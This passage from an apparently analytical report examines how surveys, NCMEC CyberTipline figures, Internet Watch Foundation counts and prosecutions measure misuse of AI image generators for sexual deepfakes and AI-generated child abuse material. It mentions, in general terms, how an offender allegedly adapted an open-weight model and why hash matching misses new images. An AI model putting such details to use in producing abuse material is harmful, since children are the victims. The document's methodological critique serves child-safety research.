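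Rates also differ greatly by age. In the German survey, 27.6% of adults under 40 said they had made AI-generated pornography in the past year, compared with 4.3% of those aged 40 to 59 and 1.6% of those over 60. A survey of all adults can therefore give a much lower figure than a survey of young adults, even if the young adults in both behave the same way.

### Why Steel's figure is so high

According to Steel's abstract, 55.3% of the teenagers surveyed had created at least one image with a nudification tool. The results section describes these as images the teenagers made of themselves. US federal law treats sexual images of minors as illegal even when the minor makes them, but a teenager who makes one of herself is not abusing a classmate. Steel also asked about making images of other teenagers without permission, but reported the percentage only in a supplementary table.

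The focus on self-images explains part of the gap with other surveys, but a comparison with Thorn's survey suggests that something else was wrong. In Steel's survey, 36.3% of teenagers said that someone had made a nude AI image of them without consent. In Thorn's, conducted about three months earlier, 6% said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The questions are similar, so differences in definition are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

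The second comparison is with ordinary sexting. About 13% of the teenagers in Thorn's survey had ever shared a sexual image of themselves, by any means. In Steel's survey, 44% had shared one made with a nudification tool. It is hard to believe that sharing an AI-generated nude of oneself was more than three times as common as sharing any nude at all.

Recruitment may be part of the explanation. Steel used a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Panel members sign up to answer questions in return for rewards such as gift cards. Quotas made the sample resemble American teenagers demographically, but it was not random.

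| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Parents who saw the consent form | 9,098 |
| Parents who agreed | 967 |
| Teenagers who agreed | 936 |
| Removed for an incomplete survey or a failed quality check | 115 |
| Removed for giving an age outside 13–17 | 264 |
| Responses analysed | 557 |

Only about 6% of the parents who saw the form had a child in the final sample. Steel acknowledges that parents could read all the questions first, and that the children of those who refused may behave differently. But the difference would have to be very large to fully explain the survey's high rate. Suppose the true rate among the children of all 9,098 parents was 8%, or 728 children. The 308 who said yes in the survey would leave 420 among the other 8,541, a rate of about 5%. Teenagers in the survey would then have been 11 times as likely as the others to have used the tools. Parents mostly don't know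 whether their children have done this, so it is hard to see how their decisions could have separated users from non-users so well.

Careless answers are another possible cause of the high figure. Steel offered five answers, from "I have never done this" to "I have done this on a regular basis". Four of the five counted as having done it, so someone who clicked at random had an 80% chance of being counted. If the true rate was 8%, about two-thirds of the sample would have had to click at random to produce the 55.3% figure. That also seems unlikely, because Qualtrics removed people who answered very fast or gave the same answers throughout, and Steel added an attention check.

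However, it is worrying that more than a quarter of the 936 were removed for giving an age outside the range, even though Qualtrics had recruited them through parents who were supposed to have a suitable child. Some may have been parents answering in their child's place, or adults who wanted the reward. The survey screened out adults who gave their real age, but it could not detect any who claimed to be 15.

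Steel found no significant differences between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, or between teenagers who answered alone and the 20% who had a parent with them. Teenagers with a parent present would presumably be less willing to admit to making nude images, but there were only about 110 of them, so Steel could have missed a moderate difference.

Self-selection, careless answers and ineligible respondents probably all raised the survey's figures, though nobody can say by how much. Steel regards the figures for victims as a lower bound because the survey did not cover abuse by adults, but this assumes the answers were accurate. Common Sense Media's later survey used a broader definition and surveyed more than twice as many teenagers, and its figure of 8% is a better guide to how many American teenagers make AI sexual content.

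That survey also recruited from opt-in panels through parents, who handed their device to the child, so some teenagers may have worried that a parent would see their answers. Teenagers in later focus groups thought the numbers matched what they saw among their peers or seemed low, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*. But the groups included only ten teenagers, who were reacting to figures the researchers had shown them.

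### False yeses when few people have done something

Most people assume that surveys about crimes underestimate them, because criminals lie. When the crime is rare, however, a survey can easily overestimate it, for the same reason that an imperfect detector does. Suppose that 2% of people have made a sexual deepfake and all of them admit it, but 5% of everyone else says yes by mistake, as a joke or to finish quickly. The survey will show

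2% + (5% × 98%) = 6.9%

and about 71% of the people who said yes will be innocent.

When only one person in a hundred has done something, 99 people could falsely say yes for every one who could falsely say no. The public health researcher David Hemenway made this argument in 1997 about a survey-based estimate that Americans used guns in self-defence about 2.5 million times a year. He pointed to a 1994 poll whose answers implied that 1.2 million Americans had been in personal contact with aliens.

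Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz, who had conducted the gun survey, replied that this was one-sided, because people also conceal gun uses that might have been illegal. People conceal making sexual deepfakes too, perhaps often, but this can lower the result by no more than the true rate. If 2% of people have made sexual deepfakes and they all deny it, the result falls by two percentage points. False yeses from about one in 49 of the others would bring it back to 2%, the correct total, even though nobody who said yes had made one.

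Mistaken yes answers matter most when researchers go on to ask the people who said yes about their motives and methods. In Thorn's survey of 1,200 people, only 24 said they had made deepfakes of others. If 1% of all respondents had answered yes by mistake, half of those 24 would never have made one. Thorn describes its findings about this group as directional.

Some findings about perpetrators are surprising enough to raise the same suspicion. Hedrih reports that people who had shared sexual deepfakes more often said these showed men (56%) than women (41%). By contrast, nearly all of the most popular celebrity variants on Civitai depict women. Men may share such images of male friends as jokes, which would not require a Civitai variant. But the finding could also come from people who say yes to every question, since they would report sharing images of both sexes.

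A similar pattern appears among victims. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on what is probably the same survey, in which 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women said they had been victims. Men may be targeted more often, for instance for blackmail, but the gap could also arise if more men than women answered carelessly. Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

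### Opt-in panels

Careless and dishonest answers are a particular problem in opt-in panels, where people volunteer to join and earn a small reward for each survey. Most of the surveys discussed here used such panels. The alternative, recruiting panel members from randomly chosen addresses or phone numbers, costs much more.

In 2023 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared answers from opt-in samples and randomly recruited panels with 28 known facts about the population, such as the share of people who receive certain government benefits. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the randomly recruited panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the average error in the opt-in samples was about 11 points. In another test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share is practically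 zero.

An error of several percentage points matters little when a poll asks which of two candidates people prefer, but it can be several times the true prevalence of making deepfakes. Such errors also make age differences hard to interpret. Hedrih reports that younger adults were more likely to admit to sexual deepfake abuse, and the German survey found its highest rates among adults under 40. Young people probably do make more deepfakes, but unreliable answers in opt-in panels would produce the same pattern.

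Döring and colleagues invited 85,136 panel members, and 5.6% opened the survey. They warn that people who join online panels may be more comfortable with new technology and with disclosing sensitive information. Their quotas gave the sample the right mix of men and women and of age groups, but could not correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents.

Some opt-in surveys are still useful despite these problems. False yeses are part of the total, so a low total limits how common they can have been. In the survey behind the 1.8% figure, at most about 1.8% of respondents who had not made a deepfake can have wrongly said yes, and in Belgium, where the total was 0.3%, almost none did. The sequence of questions probably reduced false yeses, since a careless respondent had to say yes several times to be counted as having made a deepfake video.

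### Letting people answer without confessing

Reducing false yeses doesn't correct for people who have made deepfakes but deny it. Some survey methods try to encourage honesty by making it impossible to tell from any one person's answer what they have done. The oldest is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965.

In one version, each respondent secretly flips two coins. If the first lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the respondent says yes when the second coin shows heads and no when it shows tails. A yes therefore doesn't prove that the respondent has made a sexual deepfake, because the coins may have produced it.

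Someone who has made a deepfake will say yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, which we can call π<sub>1</sub>. Someone who has not will say yes with probability 0.25, or π<sub>0</sub>. If *p* is the true prevalence, the expected share of yes answers is

share of yes = π<sub>1</sub> × *p* + π<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (share of yes − π<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (π<sub>1</sub> − π<sub>0</sub>)

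This is the standard correction for an imperfect detector, with π<sub>1</sub> as the sensitivity and 1 − π<sub>0</sub> as the specificity. The coins fix both numbers in advance, so researchers don't have to measure them as they would a detector's error rates.

The disadvantage is that the coins add a great deal of noise. If 2% of people have made a deepfake, 26% should say yes. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is

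√(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence itself. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 31,000 people, compared with about 800 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

Researchers can reduce the noise by asking a larger share of respondents to answer truthfully, but this also protects respondents less. If 2% of people have made a deepfake, someone who says yes in the two-coin design has a 5.8% chance of being one of them. If nine people in ten answered truthfully and a coin decided for the rest, the standard error with 1,000 respondents would fall to 0.9 points, but that chance would rise to 28%. People who have made a deepfake might then prefer to lie.

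The method also depends on respondents following the instructions. Someone who has never made a sexual deepfake may refuse to answer yes, even when the coin lands heads and the instructions require it. If 5% of respondents always said no, the share of yes answers would fall from 26% to 24.7%, and the estimated prevalence would be −0.6%.

### List experiments

A list experiment doesn't require coin flips. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give one group a list of, say, three harmless statements. The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents report only how many statements are true for them, not which ones. If the averages are 1.16 and 1.30, the difference of 0.14 suggests that the sensitive statement is true for 14% of people.

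Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method to estimate how many people who take paid studies on the website Prolific had ever used an AI tool to help complete one, which is less serious than making a sexual deepfake. They recruited 2,500 Prolific workers and asked 504 of them directly. The other 1,996 each received two lists, with the sensitive statement added to one at random. This "double list" design makes the estimate more precise because everyone supplies information about both lists.

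| Method | Estimated share who had used AI on a study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 11.3% | 8.7% to 14.3% |
| Double list | 14.2% | 9.7% to 18.7% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so the experiment gave no clear evidence that anonymity made people more honest. A separate group of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories and their records of Prolific studies. The researchers used a language model to compare these records and found that 68.4% of the group had used ChatGPT to help answer a study at least once.

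These 408 people used ChatGPT more than the surveyed workers, about 63% of whom used it weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, and none of the other workers had, the share among all workers would be about 43%. That is three times the list experiment's estimate and almost four times the direct question's.

The gap probably exaggerates how much people concealed. The chat histories covered an average of about 1,750 submissions per person, and AI assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, so people may have forgotten occasional use. The language model could also have mislabeled submissions. It agreed with a human reviewer on 88 of 100 submissions made while the worker was also using ChatGPT, and a single wrong label was enough to count someone as having used AI. But the records left out other chatbots, which would make 68.4% too low.

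People are less likely to forget making a sexual image of a colleague than asking ChatGPT about a survey question, but they have more reason to hide it. The threefold gap therefore cannot be used to correct deepfake surveys. It does show that a direct question and a list experiment can give similar estimates even when both are far too low.

List experiments, like randomized response, are too imprecise to measure rare behaviour unless the sample is very large. The confidence interval in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment, which had nearly 2,000 people, implies a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 2% would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. A similar experiment would need about 42,000 people to reduce the standard error to 0.5 points.

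Neither method protects against careless answers. If the true prevalence is 2% and 5% of people click at random, a direct yes-or-no question will show 4.4%, because half the random clickers say yes. Randomized response will also show 4.4% on average. So will a list experiment, because random picks from 0 to 4 average half a point more than random picks from 0 to 3. Sehgal and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by making respondents complete a worked example first.

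### Asking about other people

Researchers can also ask whether respondents know someone who has made deepfakes. People may find this easier to answer honestly, and the figures are higher than for self-reports. In Thorn's survey, 12% personally knew someone who had made or passed on deepfake nudes of minors while under 18. In Common Sense Media's survey, 13% knew someone who had made AI-generated sexual content.

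The share of people who know someone who has made sexual deepfakes can be much higher than the share who have made them. If one boy makes deepfakes and the whole school hears about it, hundreds of pupils can truthfully say that they know someone who has done it. If each respondent knows 50 people well enough to have heard, and deepfake makers are spread evenly, a prevalence of only 0.26% would be enough for 12% of respondents to know at least one. But people who never tell anyone what they made would be missed, and 27% of the deepfake makers in Thorn's survey had not shared their images with anyone.

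To turn these answers into a prevalence estimate, researchers would need to know how many people each respondent knows and how often respondents hear about deepfakes involving people they know. A later survey could also find a higher figure only because schools and newspapers had begun to discuss the problem.

### Whether the tool was a downloaded model

None of these surveys estimates what share of open-weight model users misuse the models. Their denominator is everyone in an age group, including people who have never used an image generator. They also count people who made deepfakes with hosted services, ordinary editing software or an app whose underlying model they could not name.

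Thorn came closest to asking about the model by asking people how they had obtained the technology. Of the 24 who had made deepfakes of others, 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store, and 30% said they had not needed to download anything. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly 50% to 87%. Many such apps send the picture to a company's server, so if these people used an open-weight model at all, they mostly used it indirectly.

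Some respondents named the tools they had used, which included Photoshop, Canva, Snapchat and DeepFaceLab, an open-source program that swaps faces on the user's own computer. Thorn points out that making a deepfake often involves several tools, such as one for finding photographs, one for altering them and one for sharing the result. A survey question that allows only one answer could therefore fail to record that a respondent used an AI model.

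A survey designed to measure misuse among users of open image models would have to ask everyone whether they had run such a model on their own computer, and then ask those who had whether they had used it to make sexual images of real people. Suppose 2% of adults have run one and 5% of those have misused it in this way. A survey of 10,000 adults would then find about 200 users, 10 of them misusers. Even if everyone answered honestly, the 95% confidence interval for the misuse rate among users would be about 2% to 9%.

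False yeses would distort the estimate more here than in a survey of the general population. If another 100 people, or 1% of the sample, said yes to everything, the apparent number of users would rise from 200 to 300 and the number of misusers from 10 to 110, so the estimated prevalence would be 37% instead of 5%. The first question would make the problem worse because it would remove most of the honest people who had never run a model but keep everyone who says yes to everything.

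Researchers could catch some respondents who falsely say they have made sexual deepfakes by including an invented program in the list of tools and excluding anyone who claims to have used it. They could also ask which model respondents used and what graphics card they ran it on, since someone who had made a deepfake could usually answer. A randomly recruited panel would further reduce false reports, but it would have to be very large to include enough people who run image models at home.

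## Reports to the CyberTipline, the US child-exploitation hotline

Few people who make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) will admit it in a survey, but someone else may notice the material and report it. In the United States, these reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. Congress established NCMEC, a non-profit, to collect such tips and share them with the police. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

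Most of the 300-fold increase in reports over those two years came from Amazon, which was checking data from the public web before training its models on it. Very little of what Amazon reported was abuse material of any kind, so the increase doesn't show that AI-generated abuse material grew at the same rate.

### How a report reaches NCMEC

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online company must report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of it. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 18, §2258A*, companies have no duty to monitor users or scan content, but can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly failing to report. A company that scans every upload will therefore file far more reports than one that waits for complaints, even if their users are identical.

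Companies file almost all the reports. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 21.3 million reports of all kinds, of which the public made 170,193, or 0.8%. More than 2,000 companies have registered to file reports, but just over 300 filed any in 2025, and five of them filed more than 75% of the total. A change to one large company's scanning software can therefore change the national figures.

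Changes in the law can also raise the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking as well as CSAM. Their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the rise to the new duty and regards the higher figure as more realistic, so the rise should not be read as a twelvefold increase in trafficking itself.

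The main problem with the AI data is an ambiguous checkbox on the reporting form. NCMEC added the option, labelled "Generative AI", in October 2023. The technical instructions say it means that a file contains content believed to be AI-generated. However, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, had interviewed companies and NCMEC for an earlier study and found that companies used it for several different things. As she explains in her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, a tick could mean that someone had made a new image with AI, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old photograph as part of a prompt, or that the company had found an old photograph in its training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, the report doesn't show which of these happened.

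The checkbox also makes the earliest figure hard to compare with the others. NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023, nine months before companies had a standard way to mark them. Some of the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 may have come from companies starting to use the box.

### What the 1.5 million reports contained

NCMEC published this breakdown in March 2026. The percentages follow from its rounded figures.

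| What the reports concerned | Number of reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | 73% |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | 12,000+ | 0.8% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | 0.5% |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 2% |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 10% |
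| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | 3,000+ | 0.2% |
| Too little detail to classify | 133,000+ | 9% |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, leaving some 70,000 reports unexplained. The newer version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives a 2025 total of "more than 400,000", excluding the Amazon reports, and raises the number of reports that NCMEC could not classify to more than 200,000. Its categories add up to roughly the new total, so the missing reports were probably ones that NCMEC could not classify.

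The reports that most clearly concern AI-made CSAM are the 7,000 about users generating or possessing it. They make up slightly under 0.5% of the original total and under 2% of the revised one. NCMEC often adds the next two categories, which gives 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. That is 12% of the original total and about 45% of the revised one.

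The 145,000 reports without a text prompt account for most of the 182,000, and it is hard to know how many of them belong in that total. NCMEC says in one place that they involve users altering or manipulating CSAM files, and in another that they involve users employing AI to "engage or alter" a file. Uploading an abuse photograph to an AI service is presumably a crime whatever the user wanted from it. But without the prompt, we can't tell whether the user wanted a new image, a description of the old one or something else. It is also unclear whether these users typed no prompt or the companies left it out of their reports.

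Leaving out Amazon also changes the growth rate. Excluding it from only the later year gives a sixfold rise, from 67,000 reports to 400,000. But Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those counted as AI-related, excluding Amazon from both years gives an elevenfold rise, from about 36,000 to 400,000. This large increase may partly reflect changes in how many companies scanned their AI services and how they filled in the form.

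EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, used the revised total to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% since 2023. But Childlight warns that reporting practices can make the data look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM.

### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon's scanning tool compared the hashes of items from the web with those in a database of known CSAM. Requiring an exact match would miss cropped or resized copies, so tools of this kind often accept similar hashes too. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures by mistake.

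The database contained images of real victims, so even a correct match would have been a copy of existing abuse material in data meant for an AI model. It would not have been evidence that anyone had used AI to make CSAM.

Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that its tool had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them as CSAM. The other 1,093,671 (99.60%) were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

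A detector with this record sounds useless, but it was wrong about only a tiny fraction of what it scanned. Amazon gives the number of items scanned only as "billions". If it was two billion, the calculation is

false alarms ÷ innocent items ≈ 1,093,671 ÷ 2,000,000,000 ≈ 0.055%

so the specificity was about 99.945%. The confirmed CSAM, however, made up only about two items per million. For every real case that the tool found, there were about 457,000 innocent items, and 0.055% of those is 250 false alarms.

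If Amazon scanned ten billion items, the specificity would be even higher, about 99.99%, but still only one flag in 251 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the tool would have to find the same 4,376 items while cutting false alarms by a factor of 250. At two billion items, it could then flag only one innocent item in about 457,000. The misclassification formula shows the same problem for misuse by one user in a thousand, but real cases were hundreds of times rarer in Amazon's data.

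Amazon's figures also don't measure how much CSAM was in the data. The reviewers looked only at what the tool had flagged, so the 4,376 items exclude anything it missed, including any abuse images that were not in the database.

Having people check the flags before reporting them would have prevented the problem. Amazon already had reviewers verify each match in Amazon Photos, its storage service for customers, which reported 21,437 images involving 3,069 accounts in 2025. Those reports are also more useful for estimating how many people are involved because they include a count of accounts.

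### How the figure spread

The misleading figure of 485,000 AI-related reports to NCMEC in six months first became public in July 2025, when the New York Times reported it. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says the article's headline was "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". The newspaper explained in a correction the next day that the total included attempts to create material as well as finished material. The correction did not mention training data, which was the source of Amazon's 380,000 reports.

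In September NCMEC's blog post *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) gave a somewhat different figure for the same six months. It said AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn criticised the post for not breaking the number down or explaining that the checkbox could mean several things. By then a press release for a Senate bill had cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

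In January 2026, Bloomberg quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material (reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*). Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. NCMEC told Bloomberg that it could do nothing with the reports because they contained almost no information about where the material came from.

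Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day, pointing out that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM. She asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC replied that it was already modernising the system but that companies would still decide how much to disclose. Amazon's reports had not included the files or their hashes, and NCMEC had learned only the previous week that many were false positives.

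Techdirt adds that companies have an incentive to report too much, because missing a real case can bring legal penalties and bad publicity. Amazon had faced few visible consequences for filing hundreds of thousands of reports that nobody could use until Bloomberg investigated.

The public understanding of these reports had changed twice by April. They first seemed to involve AI-generated images, and then copies of real abuse photographs. When Amazon finished its review, it found that nearly all involved neither.

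Some of the commentary that followed Bloomberg's article was too reassuring. Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", partly because the head of the CyberTipline had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". Two months later, NCMEC published the breakdown with 182,000 reports about offenders. OpenAI alone had filed about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Both numbers are small next to the 21.3 million reports of all kinds, but each is larger than the total number of AI-related reports in 2024.

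### AI-made files that companies did not mark

The checkbox also leads to undercounting. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated. Companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated. If all 11,000 were among the files that NCMEC's staff identified, the companies had marked about 7% of them.

It is understandable that few reports are marked as AI-generated. A moderator who sees CSAM has to remove and report it whether or not it is AI-generated, so has no strong reason to spend time working out how it was made. An automated system may recognise a file as abusive without recognising it as AI-generated.

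Companies ticked the same box on about a million reports with no AI-made material and left it blank on most of the AI-made files. These errors don't cancel out, because they come from different companies and are counted in different units. Amazon's error was in reports, most of which contained no file, while NCMEC's staff counted files. The hotline received an average of about three files per report in 2025, and one report can contain many more.

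The 158,000 files can't be converted into a number of offenders either, because one person can make thousands of images and many people can circulate the same one. Only 48% of the images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique. NCMEC doesn't give that percentage for AI-generated images. It may be higher for them, because people can produce many variations of an image.

NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025. Even if all 158,000 AI-generated files were among them, they would make up only about 1%. But this is a share of abuse material, not of people who use AI image generators.

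NCMEC has also identified more than 275 children as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM, many of whom knew the offender. That count certainly misses most cases. In Thorn's survey, 6% of teenagers said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Even if only one in six of those answers were right, that would be 1% of teenagers, or more than 200,000 Americans aged 13 to 17.

### Why locally run models generate few reports

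When someone makes CSAM with an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the prompt or the result, so none can report it. The legal duty to report applies to online providers, not to the developer of a downloaded model.

The images can still reach the CyberTipline if the person who made them uploads them to social media, sends them through a messaging service or stores them in the cloud. The company running the service then has to detect them. Hash matching works poorly for newly generated images because they are not in any database of known material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, but an image's hash can be added only after someone has found and reviewed the image. Until then, the company has to rely on a classifier that recognises new abuse images or on a complaint from a user.

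Because cases are lost at each step, a large number of offenders can lead to very few reports marked as AI-related. Suppose that 10,000 people use an open-weight model at home to make CSAM in a year, that 20% of them upload some of it to a service that could report them, and that the services detect 10% of those. That leaves 200 people in the reports. If companies mark the material as AI-generated 7% of the time, only 14 of the 10,000 appear as AI-related cases, unless NCMEC's staff notice others. The first two percentages are guesses, and the third assumes that the rate at which companies mark files also applies to people, but most offenders would be missing with any plausible values.

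The CyberTipline data can't be used to compare misuse of open-weight models with misuse of hosted ones. OpenAI's 75,000 reports reflect both how people use its products and how thoroughly it monitors them. A developer of open-weight models might file none, even if more people use its models for abuse. The *International AI Safety Report* describes modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM, whereas ranking companies by their reports would suggest the opposite. NCMEC's published categories also don't distinguish between kinds of model.

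Some indirect users of open-weight models appear in the data, because websites and apps built on these models have the same duty to report as other online companies. However, NCMEC lists Invoke AI, whose image-making software runs open-weight models, among the companies that file too many reports without enough information to locate the offence.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and has it removed, avoids the checkbox problem by having its own analysts assess each image. They act on reports from the public and search for material, including on the dark web. The IWF can therefore find images that someone made at home and posted on a forum whose operators would never report them to NCMEC.

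The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF's) best-known statistic about AI is a rise of more than 26,000% in AI-generated abuse videos in one year. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, from the IWF, has enough data to compare this rise with other measures of the same material. The 2024 figures in the last two rows are the IWF's two-year totals minus its 2025 figures.

| AI-generated material found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
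|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
| Images alone | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |

Analysts found far more videos, 3,443 compared with 13 the year before, but the percentage increase depends almost entirely on the 13. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported a rise of 26,362% based on 3,440 videos. Adding three more videos raised it by 23 percentage points. If analysts had found another 13 videos in 2024, the percentage would have been about half as large.

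The half-year figures have the same weakness. The Japan Times reported that the IWF found 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. The number of webpages with AI-generated material rose by 400% between those periods, but only from 42 to 210.

The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. A single forum can contain thousands of images. The average report with AI-generated material contained 36 images and videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025. An analyst who found a few unusually large collections could therefore raise the annual total substantially even if the number of people making the material stayed the same.

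The shift from images to videos may also have happened because offenders switched from making still images to making videos with new models. The IWF says that developers released several open-source video models in 2025 and that these quickly became popular with offenders. This explanation fits both the fall in images and the finding by Cui and colleagues that about two-thirds of the synthetic videos on the 4chan board came from Wan, an open-weight model. But the IWF doesn't record which model produced a video, so it relies on analysts' observations and offenders' discussions.

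The number of images rose again in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of the year, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025. (The IWF's own figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586.) The increase is so large partly because the 2025 count was low. The half-year figure is about 10% below the total for 2024, though the full-year total would be well above it if the second half of 2026 were similar.

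AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a total of 449,298 abuse images for 2025, of which 4,586, or about 1%, were AI-generated. The IWF's 491 reports with AI-generated material were about 0.16% of the 312,030 confirmed reports cited in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

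Both shares are probably too low, and they may become less accurate as the models improve. Analysts used to recognise many AI-generated images by their polished look, but some now look grainy and badly lit, like amateur photographs. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), analysts often recognise material as synthetic only because they know the victim whose likeness it uses. They could easily misclassify an image of an unfamiliar child. If 1% of the 444,712 images that the IWF did not count as AI-generated were synthetic, the true number of AI-generated images would be almost twice its count.

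## Seized devices, arrests and court cases

The IWF's analysts usually see an image only after someone has shared it, and the image may not show which model produced it. Police who seize the maker's computer can find the model, the prompts and the finished images together. A seized computer is the nearest thing to a usage log for a model that people run at home, but it covers only one person, whom police already had a reason to search.

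### The prosecution of Steven Anderegg

In May 2024, US federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man with a background in software and AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*, evidence from his devices showed he had typed sexually explicit prompts about minors into Stable Diffusion and saved the resulting images on his computer. The department alleges he made thousands of them.

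The appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (7th Cir. 2026), gives more of the government's account. Anderegg allegedly installed the program on his laptop and added components that let it depict genitals. He also allegedly used negative prompts, which tell a model what to leave out, to keep adults out of the pictures.

This is far more detail than any download count or hotline report provides. But the police found Anderegg through a report from Meta, Instagram's owner, not by looking for people who run Stable Diffusion. In October 2023, Meta reported an account that had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor, and investigators linked the account to him. The sender had also explained in the messages how he made the images. If he had kept them to himself, Meta would have had nothing to report, so cases like this one reveal much more about people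 who share images than about people who don't.

Later rulings in the case affect what a count of cases would include. Anderegg was charged with producing the images, distributing them, sending them to a minor and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision, leaving the other three charges in place. The appeals court relied on two Supreme Court rulings. One, from 1969, protects the possession of obscene material in one's own home, and the other, from 2002, distinguishes images made without real children from records of actual abuse. The government conceded that it could not link the images to any actual child.

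The government also argued that banning possession would help with the problem of identifying real victims. According to the summary in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the court held that the Supreme Court had already rejected this and the government's other arguments in 2002.

After the Anderegg ruling, someone in Wisconsin found with similar images at home may never appear in a count of convictions if police cannot prove that he made or sent them. The same person could be convicted in England and Wales, where it is illegal to possess photorealistic images of invented children. The ruling concerned only Anderegg's circumstances and does not cover altered photographs of real children.

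Prosecutors sometimes find AI-made images alongside conventional abuse material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Army Soldier Arrested for Using AI to Generate Child Pornography* describes a soldier in Alaska whom prosecutors accused of transporting, receiving and possessing abuse files and of generating images with AI. When the conventional files alone are enough for a conviction, examiners have less reason to establish what else the suspect made, so some AI misuse probably goes unrecorded even on devices police have searched.

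### Operation Cumberland

Europol, the European Union's police agency, coordinated one of the first large operations against AI-generated CSAM, led by Danish police. In February 2025 it announced 25 arrests across 19 countries. The Syracuse Journal of International Law and Commerce's *Operation Cumberland* (2025) counts 273 suspects and 173 seized devices. The Record's *Global crackdown on AI-generated child sexual abuse material leads to 25 arrests* adds that police searched 33 houses. That is about five devices per search, so counting each device as one offender would greatly overstate the number of offenders.

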